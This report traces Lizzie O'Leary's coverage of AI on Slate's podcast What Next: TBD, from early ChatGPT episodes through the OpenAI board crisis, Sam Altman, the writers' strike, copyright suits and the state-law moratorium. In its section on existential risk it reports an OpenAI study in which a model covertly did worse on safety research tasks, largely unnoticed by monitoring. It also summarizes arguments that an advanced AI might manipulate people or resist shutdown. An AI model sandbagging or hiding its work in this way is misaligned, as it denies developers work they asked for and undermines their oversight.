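# Lizzie O'Leary's coverage of AI on Slate's podcast What Next: TBD

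## Lizzie O'Leary, the podcast and its first episodes on ChatGPT

Lizzie O'Leary is an American journalist who hosts *What Next: TBD*, a podcast about technology and power from the online magazine Slate. The show began in October 2019, about three years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. AI has since become one of the show's regular subjects.

O'Leary is an interviewer, and most of the opinions about AI on the show belong to her guests. Listeners have to infer her own view of the technology from how she introduces a story and what she asks about it. Her earlier career gives some idea of what to expect.

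### Finance, aviation and regulation

Before she covered technology, O'Leary reported on finance and government. According to *Lizzie O'Leary*, a biographical page on the news-clip service Grabien, she started at ABC News, on the team that won a Peabody Award for its reporting on the September 11 attacks. At Bloomberg TV she covered the global credit crisis, the housing market and the government's financial rescue package, and she was the first to report that Chrysler would file for bankruptcy. She also worked for NPR and for CNN, where she covered aviation and regulation.

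American Public Media hired O'Leary in June 2013 for *Marketplace*, its family of business programs. She was to be the main fill-in host on all of them, including *Marketplace Tech*, and to report on where politics, policy and Wall Street meet (American Public Media, 2013). A year later she launched her own program, *Marketplace Weekend*, which ran until mid-2018. In *A note about Marketplace Weekend*, Deborah Clark (2018) told listeners that production would stop at the end of June and that O'Leary had decided to give up her formal role but would still fill in occasionally.

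O'Leary's coverage of the bailouts dealt with who pays when a confident industry turns out to be wrong, and her aviation coverage dealt with an industry whose machines need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. Her résumé is limited evidence of her interests, but her stated aims for the Slate show suggest similar concerns. In a statement that ran in Nieman Lab's *Will a merged Vox Media/New York become a bigger player in podcasts?* (2019), she said the aim was to ask how the world is changing "and who benefits from those changes (and who doesn't)." She added that she had "always been interested in unseen power." She did not mention AI, but the statement shows how she described her interests before the chatbot boom.

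### The feed O'Leary took over

In 2019, Slate put *What Next: TBD* into an earlier show's feed, the list of audio files that a podcast app checks for new episodes. This let Slate keep the earlier show's subscribers. As a result, directories date *What Next: TBD* to 2017, and the 677 episodes that Slate's page on Apple Podcasts showed in mid-2026 include about two years of the earlier show.

*If Then* was a weekly program on "technology, society, and power." Slate posted its trailer on October 27, 2017 (Slate, 2017). Two of the magazine's journalists, April Glaser and Will Oremus, hosted it. Oremus had left by June 2019. Glaser continued for a while with guest co-hosts, and then Aaron Mak and Shannon Palus took turns hosting through the summer, according to the episode list in Slate's *What Next* (2019).

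*If Then* was already critical of the industry and had covered where AI training data comes from. In March 2019 Glaser and Oremus talked to two researchers who had found that the US government was training facial recognition software on photographs of immigrants, children and dead prisoners. A week earlier Oremus had interviewed Olivia Solon of NBC about companies that collected people's online photos for the same purpose. In June, Glaser and Oremus joined two other journalists for an episode on why technology reporting had become much harsher in recent years. O'Leary had no part in these episodes, and they aren't evidence of her views, but she inherited an audience that was used to such coverage.

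On October 24, 2019, Slate told *If Then* listeners in an *Announcement* that O'Leary's show was taking over the feed and would examine "the often hidden forces shaping our world." The first episode, "Inside Facebook's Political Ad Mess," came out the next day. The show was a Friday companion to *What Next*, the daily news podcast that Mary Harris hosted from Monday to Thursday. By February 2022 it also had Sunday episodes, including one O'Leary hosted on February 20 about the failures of COVAX, the international effort to share COVID vaccines. New episodes still regularly come out on Fridays and Sundays.

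*What Next: TBD* covered automated decisions in its first few months. Slate's episode list includes "The Price of Automating Aviation" in November 2019 and "Do Algorithms Make Sentencing Fairer?" the following January. The list does not name hosts, so it does not confirm that O'Leary presented the aviation episode, though the title seems to suit a former aviation correspondent. She did not present every episode even then. Seth Stevenson, who hosted another Slate podcast, presented one from the opening weeks, which Slate promoted in *Introducing What Next* (2019).

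### How an episode works

O'Leary opens with a scripted introduction to the story, sometimes including a recorded remark from the guest. She then questions the guest, and the episode ends with a short close. She taped one episode in front of an audience at a 2023 festival, and Crosscut's speaker profile for the festival, *Lizzie O'Leary*, describes the show's subject as "technology, power, and the future."

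The guest is usually a reporter. Of eighteen episodes that Slate released in the winter and spring of 2026, thirteen had at least one journalist as a guest. The guests on the other five were a US senator, a congresswoman, a political scientist, a YouTube star who had made a film, and an actor who had made a documentary about cryptocurrency. Sixteen of the eighteen had a single guest. The episodes ran from a little under 21 minutes to a little under 35.

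The podcast relies on reporters, who come on to explain stories they have already published, so listeners usually get a secondhand account of the executive or the injured user at the center of a story. O'Leary rarely gets to press the head of an AI company. Her questions mostly draw out the reporter's account, which gives her less occasion to argue.

### Telling O'Leary's words from other people's

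An episode includes O'Leary's narration and questions, the guest's answers, and a short description that Slate publishes with the audio. Some of these are better evidence of what O'Leary thinks than others.

Her narration is the best evidence of her opinions. She reads it from a script, so someone has chosen the words carefully, though a producer may have helped write it and much of it reports what the guest has found. Her questions need more careful interpretation, because interviewers often raise objections they don't share so that the audience can hear them answered, and often offer guests a line they can use. A single question therefore proves little about her opinions, but one she keeps asking different guests about different companies is better evidence, at least of what she thinks needs explaining.

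This report attributes a guest's claims to the guest, even when O'Leary doesn't challenge them. Episodes last only half an hour, and she may have let a claim pass just to get to the next point.

The episode descriptions are the trickiest to use, because they are easy to find, quotable and often opinionated. For a 2026 episode about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Slate jokingly suggested that someone with "as much trouble getting along with other humans" might also be eager for an AI revolution. The description is unsigned, so the joke can't be attributed to O'Leary or to her guest, the *New Yorker* writer Andrew Marantz.

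Machine transcripts cause a different problem. The software that makes them from the audio tends to mangle names and drop words, and it may not mark who is talking. In Podchaser's transcript of a December 2023 episode with the journalist Karen Hao, O'Leary's narration runs into a clip of Hao and back out again with no labels, and a stray "block." appears in the clip between "glaring" and "red flag." A hurried reader could easily quote Hao's sentence as O'Leary's. Context helps tell them apart. "She says" marks O'Leary introducing her guest's view, and a sentence that makes no sense as part of O'Leary's script probably comes from the clip. If the context doesn't settle who is speaking, the sentence can't be used as evidence about either woman.

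Slate's episode descriptions from 2022 and 2023 include a line naming the host, but the eighteen from 2026 do not, so the host of those episodes needs checking. Some old episodes also carry 2026 upload dates. For example, an interview with Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, was first released on May 12, 2023, as Slate (2023) notes at the end of the description. Slate's separate podcast on internet culture, *ICYMI*, covers some of the same ground, but Slate (2025) named Candice Lim and Kate Lindsay as its hosts, so an *ICYMI* episode about chatbots is not evidence of O'Leary's coverage.

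### What ChatGPT was

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of examples, called training data. In early 2023, the American radio program Science Friday used the term for ChatGPT and for Lensa and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures.

A chatbot's training data is mostly text, such as web pages and books. The training program gives the model a passage with the next word missing, the model predicts that word, and the program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word slightly more likely next time. After an enormous number of corrections, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. It writes a reply the same way, picking a word (or a piece of one) and adding it to the text before picking the next. Developers also train the model on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies, so that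 it learns to respond to a request instead of just continuing it.

Much of what people later argued about on the show follows from this. A model trained to produce likely text will also produce plausible falsehoods, in the same even tone as true statements. Other people made the training data, often without knowing that it would end up in a commercial product.

### "Let's Talk, Chatbots," December 2022

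OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the show first responded nine days later with an episode about chatbots, *Let's Talk, Chatbots* (2022). Slate credits Emily Peck, a co-host of the podcast *Slate Money*, as its host, so the episode is not part of O'Leary's own coverage. O'Leary was away only briefly, since Slate lists her as host of an episode on lab-grown meat on December 18.

Slate asked listeners whether the world was "ready for convincing, talking computers." The description put Google among the Big Tech companies and OpenAI among the "small teams," a contrast that soon became outdated. A year later, O'Leary told listeners that OpenAI, more than any other company, "has upended what Silicon Valley means when it says AI." By the spring of 2026, the show was discussing OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

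The guest was Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter *Big Technology* and hosts a podcast of the same name. Kantrowitz (2022) had declared the week before, in *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Might Be The First Good Chatbot*, that a chatbot had at last lived up to the hype. People had found on the first day that ChatGPT could help them write code, compose essays and decorate a living room. He thought it had real limits, "some quite annoying," and noted that it wouldn't discuss current events such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

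A few years earlier, Facebook had promised that chatbots would be its next big platform, and Microsoft had pitched them as fun companions. Kantrowitz recalled that the products were so bad that people gave up on them. That failure was a good reason for skepticism in December 2022, but he expected a new wave of chatbots, perhaps the one that the earlier boosters had hoped for. He was soon proved right. By February 2023, Google had unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, and Microsoft had announced that it would put ChatGPT's technology into its search engine, Bing.

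### "Did A.I. Write This Headline?," January 2023

O'Leary hosted the next episode and interviewed Will Oremus, who had co-hosted *If Then* in the same podcast feed before moving to the *Washington Post* as a technology reporter.

In a month, the subject had shifted from whether the chatbots were any good to where companies were going to put them. According to Slate's description of *Did A.I. Write This Headline?*, chatbots and AI art had persuaded consumers and technology companies that AI was ready for consumer electronics, homes and industry, and the work had already begun. The description ends with "What's the worst that can happen?" The wording is Slate's, but it sounds like a host's opening, dry and a bit ominous, and would suit the interest in winners and losers that O'Leary had declared in 2019.

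The description was correct on that narrow point. The Google and Microsoft announcements came within weeks, and they put generative AI into search, which hundreds of millions of people already used. The headline in the title also had a real parallel. Around the time of ChatGPT's launch, the technology news site CNET had quietly started publishing articles written with the help of AI, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, which credited the site Futurism with the discovery. Slate's description doesn't mention CNET, so it is unclear whether the title alludes to it.

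Oremus gave a specific example of the worst that could happen later in 2023, on a podcast from The New Republic. A law professor had asked ChatGPT for a list of lawyers who had sexually harassed someone, and the chatbot supplied names with citations. The program's host introduced the story as an example of a bot's tendency to make things up. It is more disturbing than a wrong fact in a school essay because the citations make the accusation look as though somebody has checked it. It also involves harm to a particular person from a product already on sale, which is much closer to the worry in Slate's January description than to the fear that AI might one day endanger everyone.

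## Existential risk and the fight over control of OpenAI

The fear that AI might endanger everyone became mainstream news in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google at 75, partly because of his age. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence relates to human intelligence. Hinton warned that AI could soon surpass people and learn to destroy humanity on its own.

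Existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. "Doomer" is an informal, often dismissive word for someone who takes this risk seriously, though many prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

### Meredith Whittaker and the people already at risk

The show's guest on May 12, 2023, was Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the encrypted messaging app, and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University. That month she told Fast Company that Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. The magazine reported that Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly because she had organized employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones.

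Slate also published a written interview with Whittaker, "A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of." It is probably an edited version of the podcast conversation, since the guest is the same and the themes match Slate's description of the episode. But the long extracts in Belshaw's blog post, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, name neither O'Leary nor the podcast. They are good evidence of Whittaker's views, but they don't show what O'Leary asked.

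In the written interview, Whittaker described AI as statistical systems that make predictions from large amounts of data. The companies she had in mind had gathered that data through surveillance, or something close to it, and then presented the results as intelligent or fit to make decisions about people's lives, even though the data was often "very flimsy." She saw the danger in a handful of corporations that held detailed files on billions of people and increasingly ran the computing that other institutions depend on. She didn't think this was inevitable, saying, "We know who the actors are, we know where they live."

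She objected to the focus on existential risk because, she argued, AI systems were already harming low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. If AI becomes an emergency only when it threatens all of humanity, she said, everyone has to wait until it threatens "the most privileged person in the entire world."

This is a strong argument about attention, and a fair complaint against anyone who brings up extinction to change the subject. It is weaker as an answer to Hinton, because whether people could lose control of an AI system doesn't depend on who has suffered from AI so far, and a disaster that killed everyone would kill the low-wage workers too. People can also worry about both. In *machines of ruthless efficiency*, Carlini urged the two groups to stop fighting, because the fear of doom mostly takes the critics' existing worries "one step further." He also wanted the people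 worried about doom to talk more about the risks the public is willing to hear about.

Slate sided with Whittaker in its description of the episode. *Who's Afraid of A.I.?* (2023) placed the fight for the future on the picket lines of the Writers Guild of America, whose members had gone on strike that month, and said it "doesn't look like war with Skynet," the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Ten days later Whittaker discussed the strike on public radio. The union wanted studios to promise restrictions on AI and warned that the technology could undermine writers' job security and the quality of their scripts, according to WBUR's *Striking Hollywood writers are on the frontline of a labor fight* (2023). The strike suits her argument because the writers knew who was making the decisions and could bargain with them.

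Slate re-aired the interview on December 31, 2023, in a series of the year's "biggest, strangest, and best stories." By then, a dispute that involved existential risk had nearly broken up OpenAI.

### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to help humanity. It later added a profit-making arm, with a cap on what investors could earn, to pay for its increasingly expensive research. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of the whole organization, and its directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of the investors' return. They could fire the chief executive if they thought he was leading the company astray. On Friday, November 17, 2023, they fired Sam Altman, who held that job.

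Slate broke from the show's usual schedule to release "Inside OpenAI's Implosion" the following Tuesday, according to MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast What Next*. The guest was Mike Isaac, a *New York Times* technology reporter. The episode was soon out of date, because OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return late that night.

O'Leary returned to the subject on December 1 with Karen Hao, a contributing writer for *The Atlantic* who was working on a book about the AI industry. Slate's *A Moral War for A.I* asked how far the push for AI by Altman and his team was "a cause for concern." In her opening narration, transcribed by Podchaser, O'Leary more bluntly called the affair "a morality play for the industry." She told listeners that Altman was back in control, the original board was gone, and the idea of AI companies regulating themselves now "seems almost painfully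 naive, considering the amount of money at stake," which included $13 billion from Microsoft.

Self-regulation here means relying on a company's own rules and governing bodies instead of outside law. O'Leary's remark comes from her script and isn't a report of Hao's opinion, so it is about as clear a statement of her own view as appears on the show.

Hao was just as pessimistic about self-regulation, but she defended the directors, saying the board "kind of did its job." She thought people were right to criticize how the directors fired Altman but not the firing itself, because everyone involved had signed up for a board with that power. Altman was "a key author" of the legal structure that let them remove him.

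The structure failed because the directors could legally fire Altman but couldn't run the company without him. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Hao called the arrangement an experiment in the best possible form of self-regulation, and it still failed. If she was right, promises from companies whose boards have less power are even less reliable.

One botched firing doesn't prove that companies can't govern themselves. By Hao's own account, the directors never told employees why they had acted. More of the staff might have sided with the board if it had explained itself, so its silence is partly to blame, along with Microsoft's billions.

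Even so, O'Leary's judgment has held up well, and people on several sides of the AI debate share it. In May 2024, former board members argued in *The Economist* that AI companies mustn't govern themselves. The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Helen Toner* recommends the article to listeners. Toner was one of the directors who voted to fire Altman. The doomers also want more regulation, because they think the industry could otherwise build systems it can't control. In this they agree with Hao, who hoped policymakers would see the crisis as "a cherry on the top of mounting evidence" against self-regulation.

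O'Leary also asked whether Altman had come out of the crisis with more power. "I would guess yes," Hao said, though Altman had given up his board seat as a concession. She doubted he would have accepted the new directors unless he expected to win them over. But she was cautious, because she had thought the old board was on his side too. Her guess looks right, since OpenAI gave Altman his seat back in March 2024.

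O'Leary pointed out that the new board was all men and asked whether it troubled Hao to see so much power in the hands of such a small group. "It gives me pause whether or not they're all men," Hao replied. She thought a single woman or a single nonwhite director might have made matters worse by giving people a false sense that the board represented them. With only three directors, she said, the board didn't reflect the diversity of society, and she questioned whether it ever could have.

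Hao separated two complaints that O'Leary's question had combined, that the board was all male and that a tiny group was making decisions for everyone else. A company can fix the first by appointing women, and OpenAI added three when Altman rejoined, but a slightly larger board is still a tiny group.

Hao also worried about companies' control over what outsiders know about AI. O'Leary brought up Hao's October article on how little anyone knew about AI's spread. She had recently been to San Francisco, where every other billboard seemed to advertise an AI company, and she asked how people could tell how much the technology was already affecting their lives. "We don't," Hao said. Companies keep their work secret to protect their lead over competitors, and OpenAI also argued that disclosure would be dangerous. As a result, a patient may not know whose AI the doctor is using, how far to trust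 it or whom to blame for a mistake. Regulators face the same problem when they try to write rules for particular uses.

O'Leary asked what people outside the industry should do so that AI isn't "deeply enmeshed" in their lives before they notice. Hao suggested that parents ask teachers which AI products they use in class, and that residents ask local officials how they plan to buy such tools and who will be responsible for them. She also told consumers to think about which companies they give money to. This advice is sensible but hard to follow because, as Hao had just explained, people often can't find out whose AI they are dealing with.

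### Karen Hao on what the doomers fear

O'Leary described the ideological split at OpenAI, and in the field at large, as one between "techno optimists" and "AI doomers." She asked Hao to explain the fears to someone outside Silicon Valley, including both existential risk and "the day-to-day risk." Her question about day-to-day risk led to a discussion of people who worry about AI's present harms and have little patience with talk of superintelligence.

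Hao began her explanation of the doomers' case with the premise that AI systems are intelligent. She said that people need many years to get a good education, and when they try to pool what they know, they disagree or interpret it differently. A digital system can learn from its data within months and pass on what it has learned instantly. A trained chatbot model, for example, is a very large file of numbers, and a copy of the file has all the abilities of the original.

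From there, developers might quickly create something smarter than people at many tasks. It could outsmart and manipulate them. If its goal was to keep existing and people got in the way, it might destroy them.

Hao called the scenario "extremely hypothetical." She said scientists don't agree on what intelligence is, so it is hard to say whether anyone is building it. She also doubted that a digital system could do much in the physical world, since people are dangerous partly because they have bodies and can move around. O'Leary didn't challenge any of this. When Hao first mentioned the problem of defining intelligence, O'Leary said, "Right, like what is intelligence?"

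Hao's version is weakest where it makes survival the machine's objective. The argument doesn't need that step, because staying switched on would help a machine with almost any goal. Altman once put the argument better, in a passage that appears in Offline's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*. He thought it more probable that a superhuman machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal.

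AI's lack of a body doesn't settle the question either, because software can persuade or pay people to act for it, and governments can connect it to machines. The show came close to this subject in November 2025 with "If You Give A.I. a Nuke," an episode with Vox correspondent Josh Keating. In its description of the episode, as listed by MyPodcastData, Slate assumed that AI would enter American defense systems and asked how much decision-making people were giving up.

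Hao said that people concerned with present harms don't think anyone needs to settle what intelligence is. They point out that self-driving cars have already killed pedestrians, facial recognition has contributed to the wrongful arrests of Black men in the United States, and hiring algorithms have learned to reject women.

She also gave the doomers' reply that they are trying to see beyond today's technology and that any claim about the future has to be hypothetical. In her account, the present-harms camp answers that fixing today's problems would naturally lead to better AI, and that forecasts are worthless if they ignore how AI behaves among people.

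The doomers' reply is good but incomplete. Nobody can produce a past example of human extinction, and aviation regulators don't wait for a new airliner to crash before asking how it might. But a forecast still needs some observable evidence, and the doomers had less of it in 2023 than they do now.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers called the work safety research and about 16 percent when they called it research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the company thought that refusing openly would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

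That was a real system covertly holding back work its developers had asked for, and OpenAI could measure the effect without first defining intelligence. It is a long way from a machine that destroys humanity, but it is the kind of evidence the present-harms camp asks for. "Extremely hypothetical" still reasonably describes the end of the story Hao told, but it no longer fits the part about AI systems deceiving the people in charge of them.

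Hao explained the doomers' position fairly, but she was a skeptic summarizing other people's views. A search of the show's guests found no researchers who take existential risk seriously.

### "Who Is Sam Altman Anyway?," April 2026

In 2023, O'Leary asked Hao whether "little breadcrumbs" about the reasons for Altman's firing would come out over the next few months. Hao thought only the few people who knew the reasons could reveal them, and that Altman and the board badly wanted to project stability.

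Hao later gave her own explanation in her book *Empire of AI*. According to Big Think's summary, she described an ideological rift in OpenAI's leadership. Both sides wanted humanity to benefit from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for technology that can do whatever people can do. Altman's side argued that only a for-profit company could raise the necessary money, while the other side feared that private investors would interfere with the mission.

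She returned to the podcast in May 2025 to discuss the book. In the subtitle of *Inside OpenAI's Empire* (2025), Slate promised to explain how OpenAI had persuaded everyone that AGI was inevitable and that the company had to control it. The show had presented a struggle between two groups inside OpenAI in 2023, but Slate's new description treated the company as a single body "obsessed" with building AGI, even if it didn't quite know what AGI was.

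An ideological rift doesn't fully explain the fight, because Altman's own position was unclear. Hao said on another podcast, which StationLM transcribed, that the doomers and the "boomers," who want to build AI quickly, each told her Altman was one of their own.

The *New Yorker* writers Andrew Marantz and Ronan Farrow examined that habit in their 16,000-word article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They conducted hundreds of interviews, including more than a dozen with Altman, and found that he tells people what they want to hear "whether or not it's true," in the words of Crooked Media's podcast *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026). Marantz was the guest on the Slate episode "Who Is Sam Altman Anyway?" on April 12, 2026, soon after the article was published. He said on the Crooked Media podcast the day before that the firing had stayed mysterious because it had no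 single cause. People had noticed many small details, he said, and concluded that Altman was giving contradictory accounts to different groups.

Complaints about Altman predated OpenAI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2023 that senior employees at Loopt, the location-sharing company he ran in his twenties, had twice urged its board to fire him. These complaints make it harder to explain his 2023 firing purely as a dispute over existential risk, since Loopt was not developing AGI.

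The departing directors had insisted on an official inquiry into the firing, but the one carried out by the law firm WilmerHale didn't clear things up. Farrow said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the findings were kept out of writing and that OpenAI gave the public only an 800-word press release. The same firm had published hundreds of pages on the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Hao had correctly predicted that OpenAI would try to close the subject.

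The central question of the show's coverage changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, O'Leary's narration focused on whether OpenAI's rules could withstand $13 billion, while the question in the 2026 title is about Sam Altman himself. The title is Slate's and can't show that O'Leary changed her mind, but the new question follows from her earlier conclusion. If a company's rules can't restrain its chief executive, and the law doesn't do much to restrain him either, his honesty matters a great deal. His honesty may affect the law too, because the *New Yorker* article also covers how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*).

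Hao's answer about the all-male board also applies here. She didn't think any three directors could represent society, and a more truthful chief executive would still be one person with enormous power. Altman's position grew stronger in May 2026, when he won a court battle against OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. OPB's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026) reported that the company was planning to go public very soon.

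## Jobs, copyright and government power over AI

In 2023, O'Leary said in her narration that it was naive to expect AI companies to regulate themselves. The show has covered others who might restrain them, including labor unions and state governments. It has also covered the Pentagon's demand that an AI company drop limits it had set for itself.

### The writers' strike and the bylines at Reviewed

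The show released an episode on the Writers Guild strike in early May 2023, the week the strike began and shortly before the Whittaker interview. The guests were Michelle Dean, a television writer and journalist, and Anousha Sakoui, who covered the entertainment industry for the *Los Angeles Times*. According to the episode description in Slate's *What the Writers' Strike Is Really About*, the writers wanted to update their pay for the streaming era and "to get ahead of A.I."

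The description also noted that Netflix had only just started streaming when the writers last went on strike, in 2007. Streaming had since become a normal way to watch television, and the writers were still fighting over their pay from it, which gave them reason not to wait as long to deal with AI.

According to Techdirt's *The Writers’ Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023), the union demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that it not serve as source material, and that studios not train it on scripts covered by the union's contract. The second demand involves a lot of money, because a writer who adapts existing material, such as a novel, can get a lesser credit and less pay than one who invents the story. If a chatbot's output counted as source material, a studio could generate a rough plot in a minute and pay a person the lower rate to turn it into a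 script.

In Techdirt's paraphrase, the studios proposed talking about it the following year. Techdirt supported the strike and thought the AI demands were a mistake, but it pointed out that a year was a very long time in AI and that the studios knew this.

The strike lasted 148 days. In *Storytelling and the Strike*, the screenwriter John August (2023) told listeners in October that the union had ratified a new contract. The contract largely met the first two demands. AI output doesn't count as literary or source material, studios can't require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The two sides reached no settlement on training AI with members' scripts, and the union only kept its right to argue that such training is illegal.

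This was a good result for Whittaker's side of the argument, but few workers can stop production across an entire industry. A search found no episode on that summer's actors' strike, which also involved AI.

A month after the writers ratified their contract, the show covered a much smaller workplace. *Will A.I. Take My Job?*, released on November 12, 2023, is about a review website that was "suddenly flush with new bylines" while its newsroom was negotiating with management. The guest was Will Sommer, then a media reporter at the *Washington Post*. Slate asked whether the new contributors were people or "the first clumsy incursion of A.I." into the newsroom.

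In October, staff at Reviewed, a product-testing website owned by *USA Today* publisher Gannett, noticed shopping articles by writers they had never heard of and could find little trace of online. The prose was stilted and repetitive. The staff's union accused Gannett of publishing AI-written articles. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Gannett had paused an experiment with automated reports on high school sports that August after readers mocked the results.

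Gannett denied that AI had written the articles and said that freelancers working for an outside marketing company, AdVon Commerce, had produced them. It conceded that the pages fell short of its editorial standards and took them down.

Nobody has publicly proved who or what wrote the Reviewed articles. The staff had good reason to doubt the bylines, but a false or untraceable name doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text. Later reports about AdVon make the denial harder to accept. Two weeks after the episode, Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product articles under the names of invented people with AI-generated portraits. The magazine's publisher said the articles came from AdVon, which had assured it that humans wrote them. In May 2024, Futurism published accounts from former AdVon workers who said the company did use AI to generate articles.

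The company's answer, even if true, wasn't much comfort to the staff. Management had found a way to fill the site without them during contract talks, and cheap freelancers weaken a union's position in much the same way as cheap software. Gannett closed Reviewed in November 2024. The episode's title is about whether AI will take someone's job, but here AI is hard to separate from outsourcing and a weak business.

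The show's later episodes on particular jobs focused less on AI replacing workers. In early 2026, it discussed doctors who already used AI to take notes during appointments, and whether chatbots were ready to give medical advice. Later that year, its guest was Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. Slate said the federal government was leaving teachers to work out how to bring AI into the classroom, "if at all."

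### Who owns the training data

The writers' contract left open whether a company may train AI on other people's work without permission, and that question has gone to the courts. A search found no episodes of the show about these lawsuits, although the work of Slate's writers could also end up in training data.

In the best-known case, the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The case depends largely on fair use, the part of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A judge considers the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. A short quotation in a book review usually qualifies as fair use easily, but copying millions of whole articles to build a commercial product is a much harder case.

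The *Times* argues that ChatGPT competes with it, as NPR's *'New York Times' sues over AI using its articles without permission* (2023) reported. This matters for the market test because some people who can get the substance of an article from a chatbot won't visit the newspaper's site or pay for a subscription. The *Times* also says that ChatGPT has reproduced long passages of its articles almost word for word. The newspaper wants damages and the destruction of AI models and training data that contain its work.

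OpenAI says training on published articles is fair use. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company accuses the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday" and points out that the *Times* uses AI too. OpenAI also says publishers can opt out, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Opting out is useful for articles nobody has collected yet, but it does little for a newspaper whose archive has already been used to train a model.

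The two sides argued before a federal judge in January 2025, in a hearing that Allyn (2025), in *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court for copyright infringement*, called "pretty contentious." The judge let the main claims go ahead that spring. The newspaper has spent more than $20 million on the case, and its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, has no plans to give up, according to AInauten's *Can the New York Times Save Journalism From Our AI Overlords?*

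Book authors who sued Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, got a faster but mixed answer. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally scan printed books and train AI on them, but that downloading pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic agreed that August to pay at least $1.5 billion, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025). A book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and was registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it.

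The authors won on piracy but lost on training. Charles Graeber, one of the authors who sued, told WNYC in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that he was entitled to about $3,100 for each of two books. After more than two years of travel and passed-up jobs, he said, "I'm much poorer for this settlement." Anthropic paid because of how it got the books, so a company that buys its copies could avoid such a payment.

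Alsup's ruling helps OpenAI, but it doesn't decide the *Times* case. Other federal trial judges don't have to follow it. The authors in his case also hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, while the *Times* makes that kind of claim about ChatGPT.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In 2025, Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for a decade. Journalist Will Oremus, whom O'Leary had interviewed about chatbots in January 2023, was the guest on "How A.I. Lost (and Won) the Big Beautiful Debate" on July 6, 2025. President Trump had signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package, two days earlier. A search for episodes on earlier AI bills or hearings found none.

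The House's version of the bill barred states and local governments from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decisions" for ten years, according to AZ AI Agenda's *Big, beautiful blockage*. It made exceptions, including for general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The term "automated decisions" covers far more than chatbots and could include software that screens job applicants or helps a judge decide on a sentence, which the show covered in January 2020.

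The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* explains that supporters of the ban wanted to prevent a patchwork of conflicting state rules and give Congress time to write national ones. This is a reasonable concern, especially for a small company that can't afford lawyers in fifty states. But the ban would have started at once, and Congress had no national rules ready and might never have passed any. Ten years is also a long time in this field, since ChatGPT was less than three years old. Forty state attorneys general opposed the ban, and two Republican legislators in Arizona asked senators to remove it.

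In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but requires its provisions to have a real effect on the budget. A plain ban on state laws would have had trouble meeting that test, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal money. The last version shortened the ban to five years, and states that broke it would lose access to a $500 million fund for AI development, according to TechYes.

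That version seemed to have enough votes to pass on the morning of the final debate, even though Democrats and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, were expected to vote no. Overnight, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the five-year compromise with Cruz, abandoned it because she thought it left children and artists unprotected. Tennessee had recently passed a law to stop people from using AI to copy musicians' voices. By about four in the morning, after a record 45 rounds of votes, the ban had failed.

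The Center for American Progress reports that the final count was 99 to 1. That overstates the opposition to the ban, because once the deal had collapsed, senators had little reason to keep supporting the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

The rest of the act supports the "(and Won)" in Slate's title. The act let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment and domestic research immediately instead of over several years, which is valuable to companies filling data centers with expensive chips. It also included money for military AI. Although the industry had failed to get rid of the state rules, it hadn't had to accept a comprehensive federal AI law either.

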